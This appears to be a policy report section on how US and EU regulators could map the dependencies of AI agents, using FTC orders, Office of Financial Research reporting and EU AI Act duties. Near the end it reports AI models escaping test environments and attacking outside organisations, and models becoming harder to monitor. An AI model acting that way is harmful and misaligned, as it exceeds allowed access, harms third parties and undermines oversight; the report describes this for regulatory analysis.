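The vendor might do some training, since the definition includes fine-tuning, in which a firm adjusts a finished model for a particular job. Suppose it fine-tunes a model with 100 billion parameters on a billion tokens (fragments of words) from old invoices. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so this would take about 6 × 10^20 operations. The threshold is about 170,000 times higher. If the Bureau lowered the threshold enough to cover the vendor, it would also cover many university laboratories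 whose models aren't connected to anything, but it still wouldn't cover the bank.

A better trigger would depend on what the agents do. For a bank, it could be the value of the payments its agents made in a quarter, and for a vendor, the number of firms using its product. Firms already have these figures or can easily count them. The Bureau would also need to define an agent. The proposal defines an "AI system" as any software or hardware that operates even partly using AI, which would include a spam filter. NIST's description, which mentions discretionary actions, would be a better starting point.

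The definition of "covered U.S. person" is already broad enough to include an American bank, vendor, developer or cloud host. It leaves out foreign companies, even those an American bank depends on. The bank's European business is covered if it is a branch, but not if it is a subsidiary incorporated abroad.

If 1,000 firms each spent 333 hours a year on reporting, the total would be 333,000 hours instead of 5,000, although a simpler form would reduce it. In 2024 the Bureau certified that the rule would not significantly affect many small businesses, which can include firms with revenue of up to $47 million a year, depending on the industry. It could not assume the same for companies that sell agents. It could exempt the small ones, but an exempt company might supply several of the largest banks.

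**Content.** Each firm would report its own end of each link. The bank would name the vendor's product, the vendor would name the model, and the developer would name the cloud host. The Bureau could combine these reports only if all firms used the same identifiers for products and model versions. Otherwise the bank might report a product under its brand name while the vendor reported it under an internal code, and the Bureau might not know that the two entries referred to the same product. For links 4 and 5, the bank would list the outside services and agents that its own agent had contacted, along with any evidence it had of who ran them.

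**Frequency.** A developer can give six months' notice of a training run because it has to book chips and hire staff in advance, but a bank can't say in April which company register its agent will consult in August. Reports on run-time connections would therefore have to cover past activity, and the rule would have to require firms to keep logs from its first day. Fixed suppliers, such as a bank's vendor or the model that vendor uses, are easier to report. The Bureau could ask only for changes, as it proposed to do for companies that had answered the 2024 survey in full.

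Because the reports cover a past quarter, their information can be months old. If the agent contacted a new service on 2 January, the bank would mention it in the notice of 15 April at the earliest. If the Bureau sent its questions on 15 April, the full answer could arrive as late as 15 May, more than four months after the contact. The Bureau could shorten the delay by collecting one randomly chosen day of logs each month. This would probably find the services that many banks' agents use every day, but it could easily miss a service that an agent contacted only once, on the day the agent paid a fraudster.

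## Special orders and data collection by US competition and financial agencies

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer-protection law, could send agent vendors a questionnaire without writing a new rule or finding a link to national defence. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act (15 U.S.C. 46(b)) lets it order firms to file reports even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law, but this power generally doesn't cover banks. The Office of Financial Research, a unit of the US Treasury, can make banks and other financial companies report, but not most of their technology suppliers.

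### Section 6(b) of the FTC Act

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which Congress passed in 1914, is well suited to mapping a firm's connections. As codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, it lets the FTC require any person, partnership or corporation whose business affects commerce to give written answers about its business, conduct and management, and about its "relation to other corporations, partnerships, and individuals". The FTC chooses the form of the answers, sets a reasonable deadline, and can require that they be given under oath.

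The reports can be annual or special. The FTC once used the section to collect quarterly financial reports, and in 1980 Congress told it to make these less burdensome for small businesses. Its studies of the tobacco industry have run for decades. It could therefore require regular reports about agents, though so far it has designed its AI studies as single requests.

Banks, savings and loan institutions, federal credit unions and common carriers (such as railways and telephone companies) are exempt. However, the FTC may still demand a report from a bank to the extent that it needs one to investigate an industry that does no banking or does it only incidentally. The FTC can study the insurance business only if a majority of the members of one of two congressional committees ask it to.

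The National Law Review's *AI Enforcement Update* explains that FTC staff typically need a resolution from the commissioners before they can compel anyone to answer. A resolution can be short. The FTC's *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies*, which began a study of AI chatbots in September 2025, describes the subject, gives reasons for studying it and lists the sections of the Act that apply. The Paperwork Reduction Act also generally requires the FTC to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more firms. This is probably why its recent studies have involved five, seven and nine firms.

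A firm that misses the deadline gets a notice of default. If it still has not answered 30 days later, it owes a fine for each further day. Congress set the fine at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to several hundred dollars. A court order to comply is the stronger threat to a large AI company, as it is under the Defense Production Act. Anyone who wilfully files a false report risks up to three years in prison.

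The FTC may publish what it learns if publication is in the public interest, but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. It can combine firms' answers or remove their names. This is an advantage over a Defense Production Act survey, whose results officials mostly have to keep confidential. For example, if the FTC found that most payment agents depend on two developers, it could tell the public, even if it couldn't say which vendor used which developer.

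### The study of AI partnerships

The closest precedent for a map of AI dependencies is a study that the FTC began in January 2024. The agency sent orders to Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI about three partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The partnerships involved more than $20 billion of investment. The commissioners voted 3-0 to approve the orders and gave the companies 45 days to respond.

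The FTC asked for five things:

- the agreements themselves, and the strategic reasons for them;
- how much each company influenced its partner's decisions, including through board seats and regular meetings;
- senior managers' analyses of how the deal would affect competition;
- their documents on exclusivity, privileged access, and the supply of cloud computing, chips, data and models;
- whatever the company had already given to any government body, American or foreign, for an inquiry into these matters.

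The FTC's staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out a year after the orders. It describes the links between developers and their cloud hosts in far more detail than a list of suppliers could. The developers had to spend a large part of their partners' investment on those partners' cloud services. According to press reports that the staff cite, Anthropic committed to spend $4 billion with Amazon over five years. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider at the time. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service before releasing it on its partner's cloud.

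The staff also explain why a developer can't easily leave its cloud provider. Amazon and Google design AI chips that they rent out only through their own clouds, and the software that runs a model on one type of chip may not work on another. A developer that leaves may therefore have to rewrite code as well as move data. OpenAI agreed to move its services to Microsoft's cloud in July 2019, and changes to its public code suggest that it was still moving 17 months later. The cloud companies were less exposed. One noted internally that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money.

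Information also flowed from the developers to the cloud companies. At least one cloud company saw its partner's customer counts and weekly revenue trends, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. Unlike a register containing only the two companies' names, these findings would help a supervisor estimate how long a bank's vendor might wait if a developer had to change hosts.

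The public can't use much of this to trace which companies depend on each other, though. FTC staff often write "at least one partnership" or "one CSP" (cloud service provider), and they blacked out many names and passages. As a result, a bank choosing a vendor can't match each finding to a partnership, although the FTC can. Most of the figures attached to named companies come from press reports or the companies' own statements.

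The study was also slow given how few companies it covered. The companies kept supplying information until September 2024, and two months later Amazon announced another $4 billion investment in Anthropic. The staff added public information up to January 2025. They warned against applying their findings to all partnerships between cloud companies and developers.

### Later orders about AI

The commissioners voted to release the report on 17 January 2025. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, dissented in part, and Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined him. Ferguson later became chairman, and in September 2025 the FTC under him used section 6(b) for another AI study, sending orders about companion chatbots to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The study was mainly about child safety,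 but some of its questions would work almost unchanged in a survey of agents.

Item 11 of the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required each company to say which model each product used and between which dates. If another firm had developed the model, the company had to name that firm and hand over the licence or other agreement. Snap, for example, built its "My AI" chatbot on OpenAI's models, so it would have had to name OpenAI. Each company also had to identify any third party that helped generate or refine the chatbot's outputs. The FTC asked in item 22 which third parties received users' data, and why.

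The order also gave each company 14 days to tell the FTC which questions it couldn't fully answer and to provide the names and addresses of whoever held the missing information. If the FTC sent such an order to the payment agent's vendor, it could find out within two weeks whom to ask next.

In October 2026 the FTC (2026) ordered nine airlines, ride-sharing companies and food-delivery firms to provide information for a study of personalised pricing and compensation. That month it also used a different tool, the civil investigative demand, to seek documents from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is a kind of subpoena for investigating possible violations of the law, often before a lawsuit. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, according to an unnamed source cited by Curi (2026), in *Scoop*. The FTC has been able to send such demands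 about AI more quickly since November 2023, when the commissioners approved a general resolution for investigations involving the technology. A demand might reveal which outside systems an AI agent contacted during an incident, but the FTC would have less reason to ask about connections that had caused no trouble.

### Ordering vendors to list their connections

Suppose the FTC sent section 6(b) orders to nine large agent vendors, including the one that supplies the bank in the five-link example. Each vendor would have to list its business customers and every model, cloud host, outside service and outside agent that its products used in the last quarter.

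The vendor would report link 1, to the bank, as a sale. The bank is exempt from filing, but the vendor can still name it as a customer. The vendor would also report the developer in link 2, much as Snap had to in 2025. It might not know the host in link 3, but the FTC could send an order to the developer or the cloud company.

Orders to the cloud companies might be the most efficient way to find these links. All three in the 2024 study sell access to many developers' models on their own platforms, and at least one tracked how often its customers used its own models versus other firms' models. A few such companies could probably identify more pairs of vendors and developers than dozens of vendors could. The cloud companies would miss vendors that buy directly from a developer, so the FTC would also have to ask developers for their customer lists.

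How the FTC could get the logs of the agent's visit to the company register in link 4 depends on who keeps them. If the agent runs on the vendor's servers, the vendor may have them. If it runs on the bank's servers, the vendor would name the bank as the holder, and the FTC would have to rely on the exception to the bank exemption. It could argue that it was investigating the agent industry, which is not engaged in banking, and that only the banks knew what the agents did after the sale. This is a plausible reading of the text. The bank would answer that its logs aren't necessary because the FTC could get the same information from a retailer that uses the product. That answer is weaker if the vendor sells only to banks.

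Unlike section 705 of the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) also doesn't expressly authorize orders to start keeping logs. The FTC could announce an annual report covering connections from the following January, so that vendors would know what to record. But a vendor that recorded nothing could argue that it only had to report what it knew.

In link 5, the payee may be a florist. A florist's business affects commerce, so the FTC could send it an order without showing that the business matters to national defence. This is a clear legal improvement on section 705, but it helps little in practice because the FTC would first have to find out whose agent had contacted the bank's agent, and it couldn't realistically send orders to every small business that receives a payment.

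### The Office of Financial Research

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, US regulators could not quickly tell which firms had lent to it or traded with it. Congress created the Office of Financial Research in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, partly to fill such information gaps. The Office collects data for the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the main federal financial regulators.

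Under 12 U.S.C. 5344, the Office of Financial Research may require regular or one-time reports from any financial company. The reports must help the Office assess whether the company, or an activity or market in which the company takes part, threatens US financial stability. Under section 5343, the Office can issue rules, in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, on what data firms must submit and in what format. The director can also issue a subpoena, enforceable in federal court, after finding in writing that the Office needs the data and has coordinated with the company's regulator.

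Before the Office asks a regulated company for anything, even an ordinary report, it must consult the company's regulator and, whenever possible, use data the regulator already has. If the Federal Reserve had already collected a list of banks' AI suppliers, the Office would normally have to start with that list.

"Financial company" covers insured banks, bank holding companies and insurers, along with other US companies that earn at least 85 per cent of their revenue from financial activities. A general cloud company or AI developer falls far below that share. A specialised vendor might reach it, because the Federal Reserve's list of financial activities includes processing financial data for others. A firm that sells only payment agents to banks could conceivably qualify, although it would have good grounds to argue that it sells software.

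### From a pilot to daily reports on repo

The Office has used these powers to make a rule that sets up a standing collection of data on repurchase agreements, or repos. In a repo, one firm sells a security to another and agrees to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. The deal is in effect a short-term loan, with the security as collateral. The Office was interested in the part of the market where two firms deal directly with each other. These deals don't go through a clearing house, so no central body had a record of them.

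The Office began with a 2022 pilot in which nine dealers volunteered data for three days. It proposed a rule in January 2023 and issued the final version in May 2024. The rule applies to dealers and other large financial companies whose borrowing and guarantees in this market average at least $10 billion a day over a quarter. They must report each trade by 11 a.m. on the next business day, including the other party, the amount, the interest rate and the collateral. Dealers had to start in December 2024 and the other firms in April 2025.

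These loans resemble the link between the bank's agent and the payee's agent, since two parties deal directly and nobody sees the whole network. The repo data can include a small borrower with no duty to report, because the large lender reports the loan. A rule on agents could similarly make the bank report its contact with the florist's agent. But firms in the repo market can identify each other by a standard 20-character code, the legal entity identifier, and most agents have no equivalent. The Office also took more than two years to go from the pilot to the first daily reports, even though this type of contract has existed for decades.

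The Office would need enough staff to do this again for agents. The director sets staff numbers in consultation with the Treasury Secretary, so the Treasury can shrink the Office without changing its legal powers. In 2018 the Office laid off about 40 people. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to cut its funding through a budget bill, but that provision did not become law.

### Collecting the bank's side of the links

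The Office could require the bank in the five-link example to report link 1, and to name the developer and the cloud host if it knew them. It couldn't send the same questions to the developer or the host, and it probably couldn't send them to the vendor either. Banking regulators have some power over the vendor under the Bank Service Company Act, so the Office might get part of the answer from those regulators.

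For links 4 and 5, the Office could require the bank to report which outside services and agents its payment agent had contacted. Unlike the FTC, it wouldn't need an exception to reach the bank's logs. It would have to explain how the contacts might threaten financial stability. That would be difficult for one bank's invoices but much easier if several large banks' agents checked payees against the same register. A threshold like the one for repo could limit the reports to banks whose agents moved large sums. If the payee were another large bank, both banks would report the contact, and the Office could compare the two records to find errors.

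The FTC's orders to vendors and the Office's reports from banks would provide complementary information, but the two agencies might not be allowed to combine it. Section 6(f) of the FTC Act lets the FTC give confidential business information to other federal agencies for law enforcement. The Office does research and has no enforcement role, so a vendor could object to the FTC giving the Office a list of the vendor's customers. The Office might then know that ten banks used the vendor's product, and the FTC might know that the product ran on a particular model, but neither would know that an outage of that model would stop payments at all ten banks.

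## What the EU AI Act makes suppliers tell their customers

The US powers described so far let an agency get answers for itself. The EU's AI Act gives authorities some similar powers, but it also makes firms inform one another. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to give documentation to firms that build on those models. From December 2027, the provider of a high-risk AI system and its suppliers will have to agree in writing on what information and help the suppliers will give. Under the Act, a provider is the firm that develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer is a firm that uses the system in its work. In the five-link example, the vendor is the provider of the payment agent and the bank is the deployer.

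### Documentation for firms that build on a model

A downstream provider is a firm that builds another firm's model into its own AI system, as the vendor does. Article 53(1)(b) requires the model's developer to give downstream providers documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to meet their own obligations under the Act. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 53*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, contains the current text.

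The developer must give this documentation to any provider that intends to build on the model, so a vendor can ask for it before signing a contract. A vendor that buys access through a cloud company can also get it from the developer, even if the two have no contract.

The minimum contents are in the AI Act Service Desk's *Annex XII*. The items that bear most on connections are:

- the types of AI system into which a firm can build the model;
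- how the model interacts, or can be used to interact, with hardware or software outside it;
- the versions of any related software;
- the instructions, infrastructure and tools a firm needs to integrate the model;
- the methods of distribution, the licence and the acceptable-use policies.

The rest covers the model itself, including its number of parameters, its maximum input size, and the sources of its training data.

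For the model inside the payment agent, the entry on outside software might explain how the model requests a tool call, which the vendor's engineers need to know to connect the agent to a company register. A games studio would get the same text, because the entry covers what the model can connect to, not what anyone has connected it to. The developer doesn't have to say who else has built on the model or name its cloud host, though the methods of distribution may show which cloud platforms sell the model.

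*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) describes how a downstream provider might use the developer's model card (a standard description of a model's uses, performance and known failures) to assess the risks of its own product before writing documentation for the whole system. An error or gap in the model card can therefore end up in the documentation of every product built on the model.

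Developers have had to meet this duty for new models since 2 August 2025 and have until 2 August 2027 to meet it for older ones, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Trade secrets and open models

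Article 53(1)(b) does not override protections for intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets. A developer could, for instance, describe its model's search tool but withhold the name of the company that runs the search index. It is unclear whether a developer may withhold something that Annex XII lists. The confidentiality proviso comes before the reference to the annex and seems to qualify it, but a vendor could fairly answer that the Article makes the annex's list a minimum, so the developer must supply everything on it.

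Developers of open models are exempt if the licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and if they publish its weights, its architecture and information on its use. Teichmann cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker's view that it is still unclear how open a model must be to qualify.

The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American reporting rule. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, and the AI Act Service Desk notes that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. An open model especially good at running agents is therefore more likely to lose the exemption than one that only translates text.

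### High-risk systems after the Digital Omnibus

An AI system is high-risk under the Act if its intended use is one that Annex III lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit assessment or law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product that needs an outside safety assessment, as some medical devices do, or a safety component of such a product.

The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready, so the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

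Systems already on the market before those dates are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. If a vendor sells the first copy of a hiring agent in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design without meeting the new requirements. Switching to a different model would probably end the exemption, but letting the agent call one more web service probably would not, so an old agent could gain many new connections before the rules applied to it. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

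The Omnibus also added the term "Agentic AI" to the Act, in a list of codes for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The code helps define what each body is qualified to assess, and places no duties on firms that build or use agents.

### Cooperation when a system changes hands

A firm can become the provider of a high-risk system it did not build by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or putting an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Article 25(2) then requires the original provider to help the new one. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this help includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

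Suppose the bank in the example starts using the vendor's agent to decide which self-employed customers should get a loan. The bank becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the vendor has to explain to it how the agent fails. If the agent stops whenever a certain company register is offline, the vendor would have to say so, and the bank would learn about a dependency that wasn't in its contract. But the vendor doesn't have to explain anything if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its product into a high-risk system, and one sentence in its terms of sale could be enough to do that.

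### Written agreements with suppliers

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any outside firm that supplies a model, another AI system, a tool, a service, a component or a process that the system uses or contains. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Act doesn't set out a list of contents like the one in Annex XII, and the parties don't have to file the agreement with anyone.

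Article 25(4) exempts suppliers that offer tools, services, processes or components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless they are supplying a general-purpose model. A developer that publishes a modest open model doesn't have to write Annex XII documentation, but if a hospital supplier builds that model into a diagnostic device, Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between them. The developer may never have heard of the hospital supplier, because anyone can download the model.

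The Omnibus made Article 25(4) stricter by adding the words "AI model". It also introduced fines for breaches of Article 25(2) and (4). The maximum fine is the same as for model developers, but for small and mid-sized firms the limit is the lower of the two amounts. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials had provisionally agreed on both changes.

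These fines may not apply to every supplier. The new clause refers to the obligations of "providers and operators", and the Act defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, importers, distributors and authorised representatives. An ordinary web service that supplies data to someone else's agent is none of these. It could therefore argue that only the provider of the high-risk system can be fined when there is no agreement.

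The protection of trade secrets is also oddly drafted. Article 25(5) protects them in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but doesn't mention paragraph 4, so a supplier negotiating a written agreement would have to rely on general trade-secret law and on recital 88. Recitals are explanatory passages at the front of the Act and have no binding force of their own.

### Who would inform whom

The fullest analysis of Article 25(4) is Schnurr's June 2026 paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators and companies. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave support or input to the series the paper belongs to. The paper states that the views are Schnurr's own and that these members bear no responsibility for its contents, but all three companies have an interest in how Article 25(4) is interpreted. For instance,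 Microsoft sells models and cloud services to firms that build AI systems, and Booking.com runs the kind of website that a travel agent's AI might consult.

Schnurr compares two ways for information to reach the provider of a high-risk system. In a bilateral arrangement, the provider makes an agreement with every supplier, however remote. In a chain-based arrangement, the provider deals only with its direct suppliers, and each of them collects the required information from its own suppliers.

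A bank might build a lending system on a vendor's product that contains four agents. Each agent runs on a different developer's model, and each developer uses a different cloud company. The bank would need nine agreements under the bilateral arrangement: one with the vendor, four with the developers and four with the cloud companies. The chain-based arrangement would require only the agreement with the vendor.

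The wording of Article 25(4) favours the bilateral arrangement, since it mentions only agreements between suppliers and the provider of the high-risk system. Schnurr nonetheless recommends the chain. He argues that a provider can't make an agreement with a firm it can't identify, and that the firms in the middle know their own suppliers best. He finds some support in recital 88, which refers to inputs "incorporated by the provider into the AI system".

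His practical argument is convincing, but the chain would leave each firm knowing less. The bilateral arrangement would give the bank the names of all nine companies, whereas in the chain the vendor might pass on test results and warnings without revealing where they came from. The vendor would have a commercial reason to do so if it feared that the bank would buy from the developers directly. Schnurr acknowledges that Article 25(4) largely leaves open what happens further up the chain, which depends on each supplier's own contracts. He wants the authorities to give guidance on this.

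Schnurr also distinguishes between information that a supplier sends unasked ("push") and information that a provider requests ("pull"). Push works better when the provider can't know there is anything to ask about. For example, if a developer changes its model in a way that makes the lending system less accurate, the bank needs a warning. When the need arises on the provider's side, pull works better, as when the bank investigates a series of wrongly refused loans and wants the developer's logs. He recommends that agreements combine both.

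Requiring suppliers to warn their high-risk customers, rather than just answer their questions, would also help with mapping. To send warnings, a supplier would need a list of those customers and their contact details, and that list would show part of the network. A supplier that only answered questions would know only about the customers that had asked.

For each requirement on high-risk systems, Schnurr proposes what suppliers might share, including the purpose of an input, the tests they have run, known vulnerabilities, updates and relevant logs. He does not propose that suppliers list their own suppliers. A provider could ask for such a list, but the supplier only has to share what is necessary for the provider to comply. The provider might argue that it can't assess the system's cybersecurity without knowing which companies handle its data, but it would find it harder to justify asking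 for the name of every company further up the chain.

### How far Article 25(4) should reach

The article's scope is hard to settle for agents, because much of what they use comes from firms that have never dealt with the provider. Schnurr gives the example of a search engine that an agent calls at run time. The search company can hardly sign an agreement about a system it hasn't heard of. It probably can't claim the open-source exemption either, because free services seldom come with an open-source licence.

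He proposes binding only suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. A supplier could also rule out high-risk uses in its terms of service, but it would lose that protection if it had such a contract and its conduct showed that it knew about and accepted the use, for example by advertising its product for use in hiring. Without such limits, he argues, rules written for high-risk systems would spread to ordinary digital services, and some suppliers might refuse to serve fields such as medicine.

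The article would then not cover web services that an agent finds for itself, developers whose models the provider buys through a cloud company, or the hosts behind those developers. The provider might still learn something about the developers and hosts through the chain of contracts, but not about the web services, since no contract links them to the provider.

*Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, takes a broader view. The firm expects providers to need contracts that divide responsibilities among model developers, cloud companies, software and data suppliers and system integrators, with terms on logging, updates, audits and help with incidents. It doesn't discuss services that an agent contacts only at run time. But the Act covers services "used or integrated" in a system, and an agent uses the search engine it calls. The provider also remains responsible for the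 whole system, including errors from a service nobody has vetted.

KIBV, a German AI industry association, raises a different concern in its position paper *Stellungnahme Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It feared that large firms would use contracts to shift their compliance duties onto smaller providers, and wanted the EU to forbid this. Schnurr also accepts that unequal bargaining power may prevent fair agreements, and that voluntary cooperation may break down just when a serious incident occurs. His proposed opt-out could make this imbalance worse for small firms. If the few companies that develop the leading models all excluded high-risk uses, a start-up building a medical system would be unlikely to negotiate an exception.

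The broad reading is somewhat stronger on the text alone, because the EU's legislators did not limit this paragraph to direct contracts when they rewrote it in 2026. But the article refers to a third party that "supplies" something, and a public website open to anyone is hardly supplying the provider of a particular AI system. A court could plausibly include model developers that sell through a cloud company but exclude websites that an agent happens to consult.

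Official guidance may narrow the dispute. The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on applying Article 25 but sets no date for them. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) cover which systems are high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Businesses could comment on the draft until 23 July 2026, according to Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026). Even with guidelines, only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

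The AI Office, the Commission's unit for the Act, may also publish voluntary model terms for agreements under Article 25(4), but there is no sign that it has. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a separate working draft for public bodies that buy AI systems.

### The payment agent under both duties

An agent that only pays invoices is probably not high-risk, because paying a bill isn't among the uses in Annex III. Article 25(4) would then not apply to it, and Article 53(1)(b) would apply only to link 2, where the developer gives documentation to the vendor. The bank has no right to that documentation because it only uses the agent, but it would have that right if it built its own agent on the model.

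Now suppose the vendor adds a feature that scores self-employed payees who want a loan while they wait to be paid. This is credit assessment, so the agent becomes high-risk.

The vendor now needs a written agreement for link 2. If it buys the model through a cloud company, on the broad reading it also needs an agreement with the developer, while on Schnurr's reading the cloud company would have to get the information from the developer. In link 3, the cloud host supplies the developer, not the vendor, so on Schnurr's reading the vendor would learn about the host only if the developer chose to mention it or had to mention it to answer a question.

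The two readings differ most on link 4, to the company register. On Schnurr's reading, nobody has to do anything. On the broad reading, the vendor needs an agreement with every register the agent uses, which is impossible if the agent picks them at run time. The vendor could comply only by restricting the agent to a fixed list of registers that had signed agreements. Each connection would then be covered by an ordinary contract that a supervisor could later ask to see, but the agent could no longer check a payee in a country whose register wasn't on the list.

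Link 5 is outside the article on either reading, because the payee's agent is on the other side of a transaction and the florist who runs it isn't supplying the vendor with a component or a service. The bank may still have a record of the contact, since deployers of high-risk systems must, as Teichmann notes, keep the automatically generated logs for at least six months. But neither duty requires the bank to show those logs to anyone.

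### Why these duties do not produce a map

Both duties leave the information with firms. Under *Commitments by Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, part of a voluntary code of practice, developers promise to give model documentation to downstream providers, and to the AI Office only when it asks. Schnurr suggests that suppliers might give very sensitive information, such as details of security flaws, to an authority instead of the customer. But he says Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for this, and he suggests it to protect secrets, not to record connections.

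The documentation also doesn't let a supervisor measure concentration. To find out how many payment agents would stop if one model went offline, a supervisor has to count the products built on that model. The developer gives the documentation to each vendor. If ten vendors build on the same model, none can tell from its copy that the other nine exist. The developer may know most of them from its billing records, but Article 53(1)(b) doesn't require it to list them.

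An authority could use its separate powers to demand the documents from each vendor and then match them by model. This would give it a partial list of vendors and developers, but it still would not know which banks had bought the vendors' products, because neither duty requires a vendor to name its customers.

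## What authorities can demand under the EU AI Act

Under the AI Act, the type of product determines which authority can demand information. The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, supervises the developers of general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which enforce EU product rules in each member state, supervise most AI systems. Since July 2026 the AI Office has also supervised many systems whose makers developed the underlying model themselves. All of these bodies can learn something about what an agent depends on, but the Act ties nearly every demand to checking whether a firm has complied with the Act.

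### The Commission's powers over model developers

Article 53(1)(a) requires a developer to keep technical documentation on its model and hand it over when the AI Office or a national authority asks. Annex XI sets the minimum contents, which overlap with what the developer gives firms that build on the model and also include the training process, the computing power and energy used, and the results of evaluations. For a model with systemic risk, the developer must describe, where applicable, how its software components feed into one another. That would cover a search tool the developer attaches to its own model, but not the software a vendor builds around the model.

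Under Article 91, the Commission can request this documentation or "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the developer is complying, so a developer can't refuse merely because no existing document contains the answer. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the possible fines. The European Commission's *Article 91* has the current text.

The scientific panel, independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to request information. The information must then be necessary and proportionate for the panel's own tasks, which include warning the AI Office about systemic risks. Such a request might therefore go beyond one developer's compliance. But a developer could point out that Article 91 cites the wrong paragraph for those tasks, one that lists the experts' qualifications.

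Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model if the provider's answers are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level. The Commission may demand access to the model through an API or to its source code, and may appoint outside experts. These experts could give the model a set of tools and record which ones it calls. This would show how the model behaves with those tools, but not which services customers' agents use.

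Under Article 101, a developer that ignores a request, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, faces the same maximum fine as one that never wrote the documentation. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, compared with $10,000 under section 705 of the US Defense Production Act.

These powers bind only the provider of a general-purpose model. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a firm that modifies someone else's model normally becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the firm can't estimate the original's computing power and the original has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations. A vendor that fine-tuned such a model on old invoices with 6 × 10^20 operations would have used less than one five-thousandth of that threshold, so the Commission couldn't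 send it an Article 91 request.

### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after these enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* reported that the requests went to more than 30 developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions.

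More is known about later requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies reported incidents involving run-time connections. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

The AI Office sent the requests after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). According to a Commission spokesperson cited in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

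To answer the question about location, the companies may have to identify some of the outside systems their agents reached. But the Commission is not reported to have asked for a general list of tools or agents. As of 6 December, it was still assessing the replies. It could open formal proceedings that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

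Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, because both happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission's best argument for coverage is that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. If the exemption applies, the Commission will find it hard to demand records of what an agent contacted during a laboratory test.

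### What national authorities can obtain

National authorities get most of their powers from Regulation 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product checks. The European Commission's *Article 74* applies that law to every AI system within the Act's scope, and to both providers and deployers. An authority can therefore question both the vendor of the payment agent and the bank that uses it.

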